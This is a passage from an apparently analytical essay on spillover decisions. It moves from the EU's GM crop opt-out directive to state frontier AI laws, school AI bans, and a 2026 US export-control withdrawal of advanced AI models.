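After years of votes like the one on maize 1507, the EU adopted a directive in 2015 that lets a member state ban the growing of an EU-approved GM crop on grounds such as farm policy, land use or economic effects. The state does not have to show that the crop is dangerous, but its reasons may not contradict the EU's scientific assessment of environmental risk. A state can also ask the company to leave its territory out of the application, so that no ban is needed.

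Seventeen countries, along with Wallonia, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, had opted out by October that year. The seed companies did not contest the requests. Spain and Portugal kept growing MON 810, an older insect-resistant maize and the only GM crop EU farmers were planting at the time. The opt-out ended most of the argument about that crop within months and has lasted for over a decade.

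The Commission had also hoped that governments would stop voting against a crop in Brussels once they could ban it from their own fields, but they continued to do so, and the votes in 2017 were as inconclusive as before. A disagreement about values may continue under a rule that protects each party at home, since some opponents do not want anyone to grow the crop. Others doubted that a ban at home would protect them enough. Farmers in opt-out countries who wanted to grow the maize also had no say over their government's choice, so the losing side was now a group of people within each country instead of the outvoted countries.

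Local choice works for growing GM crops because most of the effects stay near the field. Pollen can cross borders, so the directive also requires countries that grow GM crops to take precautions near their borders. Local choice is harder to apply to food. In 2015 the Commission proposed a similar opt-out for imported GM food and animal feed, but the European Parliament rejected it by 577 votes to 75. Many members thought it unworkable in a single market, where feed can cross borders unchecked. Governments still deadlock over imports, and the Commission then usually approves them itself.

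The arithmetic behind this is simple. Let B be the benefit of a release to the place that decides, H the total harm, and s the share of the harm that falls on that place. It will allow the release whenever

B > s × H,

even if H is much larger than B. Suppose a full release of the flaw-finder would bring the developer's home state a benefit of 30 and cause harm of 100 across the country, with 20 of that at home. The state allows it, and everyone else bears the remaining 80. A neighbouring state can forbid its own residents to use the model, but criminals can attack its clinics from anywhere. It would keep its share of the break-ins and lose the repairs.

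In September 2026 the two largest American school districts restricted students' use of generative AI. New York City banned it in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026). The rules mainly affect learning in those districts, so other districts can watch the results before deciding. This is valuable because so little is known about AI in schools. A Stanford review that Education Week reported in November found 1,686 papers on the subject, of which only 52 could test cause and effect. A local ban has limited reach, however, because pupils can use the same chatbots at home.

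California, New York and Illinois use almost the same definition of catastrophic risk in their frontier AI laws but impose different duties on developers. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California and 72 hours in New York, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains that Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. Because companies do not build a separate model for each state, these audits will also inform people in other states.

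Here one state's rules also benefit its neighbours, and the strictest state can in effect set the minimum for the whole country. Companies have to complete several sets of paperwork, and voters in other states live with a standard they did not choose and cannot repeal. Both problems are arguments for a federal law. But a federal law that overrode the states would put everyone back into one dispute, and if Congress later could not agree on how to update it, no state could act instead.

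### Imposing a decision

When none of this works quickly enough, someone with legal power can decide and leave the others to object, as the Interior Department did on the Colorado River. In June 2026, a US executive order on AI called for a "voluntary framework" giving the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what foreigners may obtain, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, one of them Mythos 5. Anthropic was able to restore them on July 1.

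No other procedure is nearly as fast. Export controls allowed that speed partly because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from the usual duty to consult the public and the usual route for challenging an agency in court. Those exemptions exist so that officials can act before a sensitive item leaves the country, but they also remove most of the steps by which a clinic, a customer or a rival could have told the government what they would lose from a withdrawal.

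The withdrawal lasted 19 days, but its influence continued afterward. A developer that has seen the government take a competitor's models off the market has a strong reason to volunteer for early testing. OpenAI at first limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), published by Lawfare, an American site on national security law, calls the result a licensing system in practice.

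The label is partly unfair, because no rule obliges a developer to wait for approval, and a company that doubted the government would act could release its model anyway. But a formal licence would have advantages. The operator of a British nuclear plant, for example, can dispute published risk limits, whereas The Information reported in early November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release information on its testing framework. Developers therefore have to guess what the government counts as harm, and outsiders cannot tell whether a model was released because it was safe or because its maker had a good relationship with the department.

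An imposed decision reflects the loss function of whoever imposes it. A security regulator with full power over the flaw-finder would order vetted release, although it exceeds the clinics' bar, and a new regulator who thought more like the developer could quickly reverse the order. Withdrawing a model can also cause harm. When Anthropic's models became unavailable, customers using them to find and repair flaws had to stop, while attackers with other tools could continue.

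An authority that has to act fast can still reduce these problems by giving the order an expiry date, hearing from the people who bear the loss before it expires, and publishing its reasons once the emergency has passed. The July restoration would have been a natural occasion to explain what had changed in 19 days.
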